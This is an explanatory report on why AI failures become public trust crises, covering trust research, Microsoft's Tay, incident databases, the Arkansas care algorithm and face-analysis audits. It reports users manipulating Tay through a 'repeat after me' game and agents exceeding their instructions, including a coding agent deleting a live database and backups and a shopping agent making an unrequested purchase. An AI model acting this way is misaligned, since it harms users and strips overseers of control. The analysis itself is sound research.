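# Why AI failures turn into public trust crises

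## What an AI trust crisis is and what is usually blamed for it

An AI trust crisis occurs when an AI system fails and the public then visibly loses confidence in the system or the organisation behind it. Such crises are usually blamed on one of four causes: the developer (the organisation that built the system) tested it on too narrow a range of people; someone kept quiet about a known limitation; marketers promised more than the system could do; or the deployer (the organisation that used the system on customers, citizens or staff) left nobody in a position to catch its mistakes. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and the developer and deployer are often the same company.

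### Failures, trust and crises

An AI system failure occurs when an AI system, or the people and organisation running it, produces a harmful or plainly wrong result in real use rather than in a laboratory test. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, uses the narrower term "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard". A chatbot that gives an absurd but harmless answer has therefore failed, but the OECD would not call this an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

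*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to make yourself vulnerable to another party, expecting that party to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. The paper separates trust from cooperation. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. By the same reasoning, a person whose welfare claim goes through an algorithm may have no other way to claim, so steady use of a system is poor evidence that anyone trusts it. Trust also differs from predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make employees willing to bring him bad news.

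A trust crisis should produce at least one of three observable signs: an official inquiry, a withdrawn product, or a measured fall in trust or use. Critical articles, mockery on social media and a company apology can all occur without any of these. The signs vary in strength. A company may withdraw a product out of caution before many people have lost confidence in it, and a survey taken after a failure is weak evidence of a fall in trust unless someone asked the same question beforehand.

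*Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (Gillespie and Dietz, 2009) offers a stricter test. A failure belongs to the organisation as a whole only when it threatens the organisation's legitimacy, harms or could harm the people who depend on the organisation, and results from what its own people did or neglected to do. Requiring all three excludes minor lapses. The paper concerns employees' trust in their employers after disasters such as Enron and Bhopal, so the test applies to the public's trust in AI companies only by analogy. It does explain why an embarrassing output is rarely enough to cause a trust crisis, since people must also conclude that the output reveals something about the organisation.

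### Competence breaches and integrity breaches

What people conclude from a failure depends on what their trust rested on. Mayer and colleagues name three perceptions. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain, and it does not transfer to others, so a gifted analyst may be hopeless with customers. *Benevolence* is the belief that the party wants to do you good, apart from any profit motive. *Integrity* is the belief that the party keeps to principles you find acceptable, which people judge from its past consistency, what others report, and whether its actions match its words. The three can vary independently. A kind mentor who does not know the company can wreck a protégé's career, while a brilliant and honest mentor may feel no particular attachment to the protégé. Trust can be undermined if people think any one of the three is lacking.

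The model also predicts that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people know little about how the other party feels towards them but can learn about its integrity from third parties. Most of the public is in roughly this position with AI developers, which it knows from news reports and advertising.

The three perceptions give rise to two kinds of breach. In a competence breach, people lose trust because the system or its maker turned out to lack the ability to do the job. In an integrity breach, they lose trust because the maker or operator appeared dishonest or indifferent to harm. This second kind covers two of the three perceptions, since dishonesty is a failure of integrity and indifference is a failure of benevolence. Gillespie and Dietz similarly trace a crisis of legitimacy to doubts about an organisation's capacity, its ethics, or both.

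People can see the same act as incompetent or dishonest. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a filmed job interview in which a recruiter confronted an accountant with an allegation that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. Some students heard her accused of not knowing the tax code well enough, and others heard her accused of doing it on purpose. Drawing on earlier psychology, the researchers expected people to treat one poor performance as weak evidence of incompetence, because competent people sometimes perform badly, but to treat one dishonest act as proof of a dishonest character, because they assume honest people never cheat. On three of five measures, the best reply depended on the accusation, with apology generally working better for incompetence and denial for dishonesty.

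In practice, people do not cleanly separate competence from integrity. In a pilot study with 71 other students, either accusation lowered ratings of both the accountant's competence and her integrity. Kim and colleagues suspect this happened because they stopped the film right after the allegation, before she could reply. If so, the pilot resembles the first hours of a public failure, when people know that something went wrong but not yet why.

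### The four usual causes

*Too little testing with the range of people affected* means that nobody tested the system before release on some group that would later use it or be subject to it. To show this caused the failure, an investigator needs a record of who took part in the tests, information about who used the system or was subject to it after release, and evidence that the failure affected people the tests had left out. An audit, which is a test by someone other than the developer using a stated method, can supply that evidence by comparing error rates across groups. If a gap in testing is unrelated to the failure, it is still a fault but not a cause.

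A limitation is *undisclosed* when the developer or deployer knew of it and did not tell the people relying on the system. Proving that they knew is the hard part, and usually requires a dated internal document describing the weakness, along with evidence of what the organisation was telling users at the time. If the organisation did not know about the weakness, the complaint is about testing rather than disclosure.

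*Marketing runs ahead of capability* when a seller claims that a system can do something it cannot do at the time of the claim. Proving this requires the exact words of the claim and a measurement of the version on sale at the time. A precise claim such as "ninety-nine per cent accurate" is easier to disprove than a vague one such as "smart", which has no test.

*Human oversight* means that a person can notice, question and overrule what the system does. It is missing when nobody has that role, or when the person who has it lacks the time, information or authority to carry it out. It is also missing when reviewers develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Useful evidence includes how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they overruled the system. The overrule rate should be compared with an independent measure of the system's error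 rate, because a reviewer who never overruled the system may not have been checking properly, or the system may have been right every time.

Inflated claims and silence about known limits lead quite directly to an integrity breach. Weak testing and oversight look like incompetence at first, until it emerges that someone had raised the problem and the organisation went ahead anyway.

### Several causes at once, and the trouble with hindsight

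Gillespie and Dietz observe that blame for organisational failures is usually spread across several contributors. They trace failures to leadership, culture, strategy, internal procedures and outside regulation, which all influence one another. For example, a salesperson's promise may bring forward a launch date, which may cut testing short. An untested weakness may then reach a reviewer who has four hundred cases to clear that afternoon.

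A contributing cause is a condition that made a failure more likely or worse but was not enough to produce it alone. The usual test is whether the failure would have happened without that condition. If any one of several missing safeguards would have stopped the failure, the absence of each counts as a contributing cause. A critic can then call any of them "the" cause and be right that it contributed. For the same reason, tallies of causes depend on how the person counting divides the blame.

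Hindsight makes it easier to pick out the warning that mattered. Before a failure, that warning is mixed in with many others that turn out not to matter. Afterwards it stands out, and people find it hard to remember that they missed it. The best protection is to give more weight to what people wrote before the failure than to what seemed obvious to them afterwards.

### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a flippant 19-year-old, on Twitter and other messaging services on 23 March 2016. By the next day it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported that the tweets included a denial of the Holocaust and abuse of a prominent female game developer. Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours.

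Many of the worst examples came from users getting Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, to repeat their words. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes an exchange in which a user tried to goad Tay into an anti-Semitic remark and Tay declined to comment. The user then started a "repeat after me" game, and Tay repeated what the user wrote. Word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and others joined in.

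Two days after launching Tay, Microsoft published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, wrote that the company had built in "a lot of filtering", run extensive user studies "with diverse user groups", and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. He said a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had then exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, he wrote, but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The BBC's *Tay* pointed out that Lee did not explain what the vulnerability was.

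If Lee's account is accurate, Microsoft tested its product with diverse groups of users, the step companies are usually blamed for skipping. Those groups may have included every age and background but nobody who wanted to break the product. Whether hostile users belong to "the range of people affected" depends on how that phrase is defined, which the facts of the case cannot settle. Attackers also did not cause every bad reply. MIT Technology Review's reporter got an offensive one after a mild tease about pop music, which suggests a weakness that ordinary testing could have found.

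Disclosure is even harder to judge. *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) notes that it is unclear whether the developers knew of the vulnerability before release. Without a dated document showing that they did, nobody outside the company can say that Microsoft hid it.

Before Tay's launch, a Microsoft researcher told BuzzFeed News that "The more you talk to her the smarter she gets." Whether that marketing claim was exaggerated depends on how Tay worked, and the accounts conflict. Miller and colleagues treat Tay as learning software, which changes through its interactions and so can always surprise its makers. On their account, the claim was true, and the learning it described was the problem. The security blog flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* blames poor quality control, citing an analysis that traced the "repeat after me" game to a rule left over from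 an older, openly available chatbot library. If that is right, the worst tweets had little to do with learning, and the claim oversold the product. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* says programming choices, the training material and the trolls all played a part, and doubts that a post-mortem can fully separate them.

The last and most popular diagnosis is a lack of oversight. An AI expert quoted by Ingram said that Microsoft could have moderated Tay by hand for the first few days, even if that slowed its replies. Miller and colleagues call human monitoring in the first 24 hours a minimum professional standard, and argue that it would have kept the public from seeing any of the offensive tweets. They are probably right, but Tay posted 96,000 tweets in a day, more than one a second, so checking each one by hand would have made it a different product. Microsoft had people who could overrule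 Tay, since they deleted tweets and then shut it down, but nobody checked the tweets before they were published.

From the start, coverage treated Tay's failure as obvious in hindsight. Within a day of the launch, MIT Technology Review wrote that Tay's behaviour "should surprise nobody at Microsoft", and Inquirer Technology's *Microsoft axes chatbot that learned a little too much online* (2016) reported that one expert answered the company's explanation with "Duh!" Microsoft had some reason for optimism. XiaoIce, its similar chatbot in China, had about 40 million users, and BuzzFeed News noted that the company had seen no similar trouble there or in Japan. But there had also been warnings. Miller and colleagues argued in 2008 that ignorance of how such software will behave does not excuse those who release it, and in 2015 the media company Gawker got a Coca-Cola bot to tweet passages from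 *Mein Kampf*. The 2008 paper was too general to predict a "repeat after me" game, but the Coca-Cola episode was similar enough that Microsoft should have tried something like it on Tay before launch.

Even the kind of breach is open to argument. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the AI researcher Bryson (2016) thought that Microsoft should have known better but gave it credit for owning the mistake. On that reading, Microsoft was incompetent but honest about it. Miller and colleagues raise the possibility that Microsoft, eager to learn more from its experiment, left Tay running until outside pressure forced it to stop. That would be indifference to harm, and so a breach of integrity. Companies can influence to some extent which reading prevails. Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures and the corporate statements that followed, and identified an emerging strategy of exploiting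 uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system. Microsoft at first pointed to Tay's learning and to abusive users, but in his apology two days after the launch, Lee took "full responsibility".

Other cases leave better records than Tay did, and different records are useful for different questions. Incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI harms built mostly from news reports, show which causes people name. Audits show whether a system fails some groups more than others. Official inquiries can establish who was able to intervene, court and regulatory cases can establish whether a claim matched the product, and companies' own disclosures can establish what they admitted and when. Experiments test whether a failure reduces people's trust, and repeated surveys test whether the public's trust fell. To learn why only some failures become crises, researchers also have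 to study the ones that did not, because they cannot identify the causes from the crises alone.

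## What incident databases show about causes

Most statistics on why AI systems fail come from incident databases, mainly the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's AI incidents monitor. Researchers code each entry by assigning it to categories such as "misuse" or "technical error". The percentages they publish depend on which events the database includes and which categories the researchers chose.

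### How the databases collect cases

Members of the public send news stories to the AI Incident Database, and human editors turn them into entries. As Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, the editors accept any alleged harm or near miss to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. One early entry, about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, counts as a near miss. Because an allegation is enough, an entry does not establish that the harm happened or that the AI system caused it.

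Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. The database has a single entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Each family could have had its own entry. Crashes involving the same model of car sometimes do have separate entries. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to the number of people harmed.

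The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also takes submissions from the public. Its definition covers events that could cause harm as well as those that did, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC had 2,249 entries on 17 June 2026, against 1,505 in the AI Incident Database. The same paper found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with only six appearing in both. With so little overlap, neither collection can be close to a complete record, even of the failures that reached the news.

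The OECD's monitor uses software instead of editors to match news articles to events and classify each event as an incident or a hazard. By mid-November 2026 it listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards, roughly twelve times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. Automation makes this scale possible, but it lets in weak cases. One entry rests on an anonymous story that a company had replaced most of its software developers with an AI model. The software classed this as an incident because job losses are a harm, even though its explanation described the information as unverified.

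The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026 and had averaged more than 300 in recent months.

It is hard to say how much of this rise reflects more harm. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that editors keep adding older events, so the totals for past years also change. Atherton (2026), an editor of the database, listed 109 new entries for February to April 2026 in *AI Incident Roundup*. Atherton had spent those months searching Balkan news sites for cases that earlier searches had missed, and found, among others, a purported AI video from 2023 that used the footballer Luka Modrić.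 Atherton listed 148 more entries for the next three months. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Incidents are collected much faster than they are classified. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. According to Paeth and colleagues, when the database held about 750 incidents, one scheme classified 214 by type of harm and another classified 188 by technical cause. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes an attempt to speed up classification by using language models, with a pilot study that compared eight models against expert reviewers. For now, the best evidence on causes comes from people who classified a few hundred cases by hand.

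### Six mechanisms of harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorted incidents by how the harm came about. The study began with a close reading of more than 200 entries from the AI Incident Database, which traced the events between each system's release and the harm and found six recurring patterns. Those entries were not a random sample, and the database had since grown by more than half, so Hoffmann then applied the six categories to a random sample of 200.

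| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that create fake nude images of real people |
| Misuse | A user does harm with a system built for something else | Forum users cloned celebrities' voices and made them say hateful things |
| Attack | An attacker manipulates or disables the system | Users write prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards |
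| AI failure | The system makes an error, breaks down or gives biased output | LinkedIn's search apparently favoured men's profiles over women's |
| Failure of human oversight | The person in charge misses the system's mistake or cannot overrule it | Doctors who feared losing their licences deferred to an opioid risk score |
| Integration harm | The system works as intended but does damage where the deployer puts it | Starbucks' scheduling software saved money and left staff with erratic hours |

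AI failure was by far the most common mechanism, with 89 of the 200 incidents. In 48 incidents Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a harmful system on purpose or misused an ordinary one, since outsiders usually cannot identify the model behind a fake video. Some incidents involved several mechanisms. Most came from the unintentional mechanisms, the last three in the table.

"AI failure" is narrower here than "AI system failure", which also covers mistakes by the people running a system. It describes what the system did, not why anyone released it in that state. Hoffmann suggests that either the usual methods of testing and risk management are not yet good enough to catch such errors, or developers and deployers are not using them properly. Both explanations concern testing in general, and it is unclear from the 89 cases how many involved a group of people the developer had left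 out of the tests.

Of the other usual explanations, missing human oversight has its own category, but undisclosed limitations and inflated marketing do not. If a salesperson oversold a faulty product, the case would count as an AI failure and the overselling would not be recorded. The absence of these two explanations from the results is therefore not evidence that they are rare.

Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capability. Many of the harmful systems did a single job, such as ranking search results or calculating a benefit, and needed little computing power. Some rules apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power, so they would miss these systems.

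Hoffmann's evidence does not fully support the word "correlated", because it consists of examples and does not measure each system's capability or how widely people used it. The examples show that simple systems can cause serious harm, but not whether a more capable system causes more harm each time someone uses it. Some newer incidents also clearly depend on capability, since software cannot wreck a company's live database unless it can operate one. Atherton noticed a cluster of such incidents in early 2026, although they made up only seven of the 109 new entries.

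### Causes of privacy and ethics incidents

For *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada looked for the party or decision behind AI incidents. They downloaded 622 AIAAIC reports on events from 2023 and 2024 and kept the ones labelled as privacy or ethics issues. After adding new reports and screening out unsuitable ones, they had 202. Two researchers coded the reports independently and met weekly to settle disagreements.

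Organisational causes were identified in 117 incidents (58%), human causes in 69 (34%), technical causes in 25 (12%), developer causes in 10 (5%) and governmental causes in 8 (4%). The percentages add up to more than 100 because one incident can have several causes. For 15 incidents, the reports gave no cause.

The category names can make developers seem less often at fault than they are. "Developer causes" covers only systems with objectionable functions built into them, such as a tool that rewards users for making deepfakes of real people. If an AI developer trains its model on customers' data without asking, that goes under "organisational causes". The researchers also coded which party was responsible for each incident, and AI developers and their partners formed the largest group.

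Failures of consent and transparency were the most common organisational causes. In a typical case, a social media company trained an AI model on its users' profiles without properly asking them. The finding shows that people often object to hidden uses of their data, but it is little evidence of how often companies hide their products' known weaknesses. Both involve withholding something users would want to know, but a company can be secretive about where its data comes from and still sell a product that works well.

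The choice of cases also helped put missing consent at the top, since privacy incidents often involve it. The labels were unreliable too. When the researchers checked 20 reports with neither label, 12 met the study's definition of a privacy or ethics incident. They judged that these showed the same patterns as the main sample and carried on. That may be right, but 20 reports are too few to show that the percentages would have stayed the same.

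Two of the usual explanations, hiding limitations and overselling products, appear in another organisational category, "poor business ethics". In one case, a whistleblower at a self-driving vehicle company said that it kept marketing and deploying its technology despite knowing about safety problems. If the whistleblower was right, the company did both. The published totals group this case with those of companies that sold students' papers and other user data.

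*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* reports that victims and members of the public brought more of these incidents to light than any other group, while developers and the organisations using their systems disclosed few. This affects which causes researchers can find, because a user can discover that a company has changed its terms of service or that a shop's cameras have mistaken her for a thief, but not that an engineer asked for another month of testing and was refused.

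### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas used an algorithm to decide, from answers to a health questionnaire, how many hours of home care people with disabilities would receive through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for low-income people. Hoffmann describes how the new system drastically cut people's hours, even though many of them had the same health and needs as the year before. They complained, but neither the state agency nor the software vendor found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. The algorithm had mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and had miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people in the programme.

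Hoffmann codes this as an AI failure. That label fits the people whose hours the software miscalculated. But if the new system also cut hours for some of the other four-fifths, it worked on them as its designers intended, and their losses would be better labeled integration harm. It was also a failure of human oversight if an official had the power to correct individual results and did not use it.

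The Waterloo researchers did not code this case, but several of the categories in *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* would fit it. The miscalculation is a technical cause. Even if the vendor's own programmer had introduced it, it would not be a developer cause, because that category is for functions that are objectionable by design. The agency's faith in the results could be "over-trusting AI", which is a human cause. The lack of any procedure for catching errors could be a missing fail-safe, which is an organisational cause. So the same facts could add to the 12%, the 34%, the 58% or all three, depending on how far back the coder traces the problem.

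Of the four usual explanations, missing oversight has the best support. The people affected noticed the problem and questioned it, but they could not overrule the system, and those who could did not examine it until a court case forced them to. Weak testing is also plausible, though an investigator would need to see the test records to confirm it. Diabetes and cerebral palsy can hardly be rare among people who need care at home, so a trial on realistic cases should have exposed the errors. The facts do not support an undisclosed limitation, because on Hoffmann's account neither the agency nor the vendor knew about the error before the lawsuit. There is also no evidence of inflated marketing.

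The label matters because it suggests a remedy. Someone who files the case under technical error will want better software. Hoffmann calls the case an AI failure but mainly recommends that deployers let people challenge a decision and have a human review it. Such a complaints procedure could have uncovered the error much sooner and without a lawsuit, though it would not have prevented it.

### Incidents involving AI agents

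AI incidents increasingly involve agents, which act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. Wang and colleagues combined the AIAAIC repository with the AI Incident Database, picked out 950 candidates and checked them against the original news reports, which left 695 incidents between 2016 and 2026. Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. The system had low autonomy in 453 of the incidents (65%), with a person involved at each step, and high autonomy in the other 242 (35%), where it did much of the work alone.

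The researchers identified 12 ways in which the interaction between people and agents broke down, and an incident could involve several. The most common was the agent going beyond what the user had asked for, in 261 incidents. In 224, people could not tell where information had come from or whether anyone had checked it. In 152, nobody noticed an error before it affected other people or later steps of the work. The least common, in 42 incidents, was a failed attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human.

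All 12 problems occurred at both levels of autonomy, but some were much more common at one level. In 60 incidents people could see that something was going wrong but had no time to stop it, and 54 of those involved high autonomy. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Unhealthy dependence on an AI system occurred mostly at low autonomy (49 of 54 incidents), because a person can become attached to a chatbot that only talks.

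From this, Wang and colleagues argue that failures depend heavily on how the deployer sets up a system, and that the same model can fail in different ways at the same task, depending on the set-up. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If Operator had been able only to report what it found, the journalist would have received a list. The argument fits Hoffmann's view that context and governance matter more than raw capability. It also gives some support to the idea that missing human oversight is a common cause, because many of the 12 problems concern what a person could notice or stop.

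That support is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the researchers were looking for breakdowns between people and agents. They excluded 68 candidate incidents because the harm did not arise in that interaction, as in disputes over training data. The Waterloo researchers found many incidents of that kind. Each study's leading cause therefore depends a good deal on which incidents the study included. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so some of the differences between high and low autonomy may come from newer products or from changes in what journalists report.

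### What the method misses

A failure normally has to interest a journalist before it reaches any of these databases. Hoffmann warns that they contain too many attention-grabbing incidents and probably too few integration harms, which tend to be dull and gradual. Companies also catch many failures themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported only 38.3% of faults in generative AI cloud services. Faults that a monitor flags and an engineer quickly fixes seldom make the news. The databases therefore under-represent cases where safeguards worked, which researchers would most want to compare with the disasters.

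Researchers who work from news reports also have to guess at what happened inside the organisation, because all four of the usual explanations depend on internal facts, such as what the developer tested or who knew about a weakness. In borderline cases, Hoffmann assumed that harm was unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. That is fair to the companies, but it means some intentional harms may be counted as unintentional.

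Coding incidents by cause can hide disputes about what caused them. Wang and colleagues list Microsoft's Tay chatbot as a case of "behavioral drift", in which a system's behavior changes as it adapts to its users. But accounts of Tay conflict on whether learning caused its worst tweets, and a reader who sees only the totals cannot tell that the cause is disputed.

High agreement between coders does not solve this problem, because two careful readers of the same mistaken article can agree and both be wrong. Wang and colleagues had two people code 139 incidents separately and measured how far their agreement exceeded chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scores for the 12 problems were good, ranging from 0.74 to 0.93.

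It would help if every database marked which of its listed causes are guesses. Paeth and colleagues describe a scheme that labels each technical cause as "known" or "potential". They also point out that some uncertainty would remain even if the law required companies to report everything, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system.

For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on top of existing AI models, surveyed 86 more, and compared their concerns with 874 entries from the AI Incident Database. Most of the developers knew what could go wrong, but they often took inadequate precautions when preparing a project and choosing a model. They also complained of poor documentation and a lack of concrete guidance. Developers may flatter themselves in interviews, but their accounts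 are still usually better evidence of weak preparation than news reports. The findings also suggest that ignorance of the risks is not the main problem.

None of the databases counts the AI systems that worked, which is a more basic gap. Studying only the cases that ended badly is called selection on the outcome. Suppose that 58% of failures involve an organisation with careless policies. If 58% of all organisations using AI have equally careless policies, then carelessness makes no difference to the risk. If only 20% do, carelessness is a serious danger. The databases supply only the first percentage. The rise from 233 to 362 incidents likewise cannot show that AI became more dangerous, because nobody knows how much its use grew in the same year.

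*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* includes the public's lack of trust in AI among the human causes of incidents. Its examples include South Korea's plan for AI-powered school textbooks, which the government delayed after more than 56,000 parents opposed it, and a dispute over AI speed cameras that drivers considered an invasion of privacy. In both cases, the incident was the public's objection to the system. The parents may have had good reasons, but the textbooks had not yet failed any pupils. This coding is circular for anyone trying to find out whether failures reduce trust, because the 34% figure already includes some of the distrust it might help to explain.

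## What independent tests show about untested groups of users

Incident databases record only failures, but auditors also count a system's successes, so they can work out how often it fails and for whom. Their results are the best evidence on whether developers test with too narrow a range of people. Audits of face analysis software have found error rates many times higher for some groups than for others. A trial of medical chatbots found a different problem. The models did well on their own but much worse when ordinary people used them.

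### How a good average hides a bad result

Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 tests of a system, 9,500 on people from group A and 500 on people from group B. The system makes 95 errors on group A (1%) and 175 on group B (35%), for an overall error rate of 2.7%. A buyer who hears only that the system is 97.3% accurate cannot tell that it fails more than a third of the tests on group B, or that group B accounts for 65% of the errors with only 5% of the tests.

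The overall error rate is an average of the groups' rates, weighted by how many tests each group gets. A developer can therefore lower it without changing the product. If only 100 of the 10,000 tests involved group B, the overall rate would drop to about 1.3%, while the error rate for people in group B would stay the same.

Reporting each group separately solves this, but small groups are hard to measure. If the system's true failure rate on group B is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 30 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be about 10%, and it takes about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1%. The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use and are independent of one another, so twenty photographs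 of one person don't count as twenty tests.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of this kind, tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses from a photograph whether a person is male or female. It first examined the photo collections that researchers used to measure accuracy. In one of these, IJB-A, which the US government had meant to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin.

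So the researchers built their own collection of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist gave the final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers combined the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another.

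| Product (2017 version) | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

*Share of faces each product got wrong*

MIT News reported that two of the products were wrong 46.5% and 46.8% of the time for women with the darkest skin, which is hardly better than guessing at random.

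The table also shows how much the overall error rate depends on which faces are tested. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4% of Adience, another standard collection, compared with 21.3% of the parliamentary one. If Microsoft's error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall rate on Adience's mix of people would have been about 2.7% instead of 6.3%, even though the product would still have misclassified one in five darker-skinned women.

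The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on South Africa alone, where the portraits were of good quality and the members had a wide range of skin types. They ran this check because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the gap. All of Microsoft's errors on the South African portraits were on darker-skinned women.

None of this proves that the companies didn't test on darker-skinned women. Their documentation gave no accuracy figures on the standard collections, so outsiders couldn't tell what had been tested. The companies may have tested too narrowly, or seen the gap and released the product anyway.

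The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017, before publication, and all three released new versions in the following months. In a retest in August 2018, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. IBM had announced an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but the retest found 17%. The figures differed because IBM had counted only answers that its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while the retest counted all answers.

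The retest added two companies that the original audit had not named. Amazon's product was wrong about 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's about 22.5%, and neither made a mistake on a lighter-skinned man. Public embarrassment seems to have led the named companies to fix the problem, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too. The speed of the repairs shows that large gaps were technically avoidable.

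### Face recognition and a wrongful arrest

Face recognition is a different task from guessing someone's sex. The software compares two photographs and scores how similar they are. It can match photographs of two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative).

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face recognition algorithms for a 2019 report. When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. African American women often had the highest rates. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such large gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the faces used in training affect error rates, though NIST did not examine the training data.

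A false positive can lead police to arrest an innocent person. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, outside his home and in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Hill (2020) reported in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* that face recognition software had matched a blurry still from the shop's security video to his driving licence photograph. Detectives then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft, and she picked Williams. The police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a face recognition match alone.

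The case fits NIST's findings, but a single arrest cannot show that the racial gap caused the error. A blurry picture can produce a wrong match for anyone. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know how many searches police ran on each group and how many led to a wrongful arrest. Two people also had the chance to question the match but didn't do so.

### The UK police tests

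Britain has since published much more detailed results. Its Police National Database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, and police search it around 25,000 times a month to identify suspects from sources such as doorbell cameras and social media. At the government's request, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the search software, supplied by Cognitec, and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The NPL took photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, which included equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of men and women.

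The NPL measured how often the software found people who were in the database, and how often it listed somebody when the person being searched for was not in it. Both rates depend heavily on the threshold, the lowest similarity score at which the software lists someone as a possible match.

| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives: all searches | False positives: Black women | False positives: white people |
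|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 11.6% |

At 0.80 the overall rate happens to be 2.7%, as in the invented example, and it hides the same kind of gap. Breaking the results down only by ethnicity would still have hidden part of the gap, because the 5.5% rate for Black people combines 9.9% for Black women with 0.4% for Black men.

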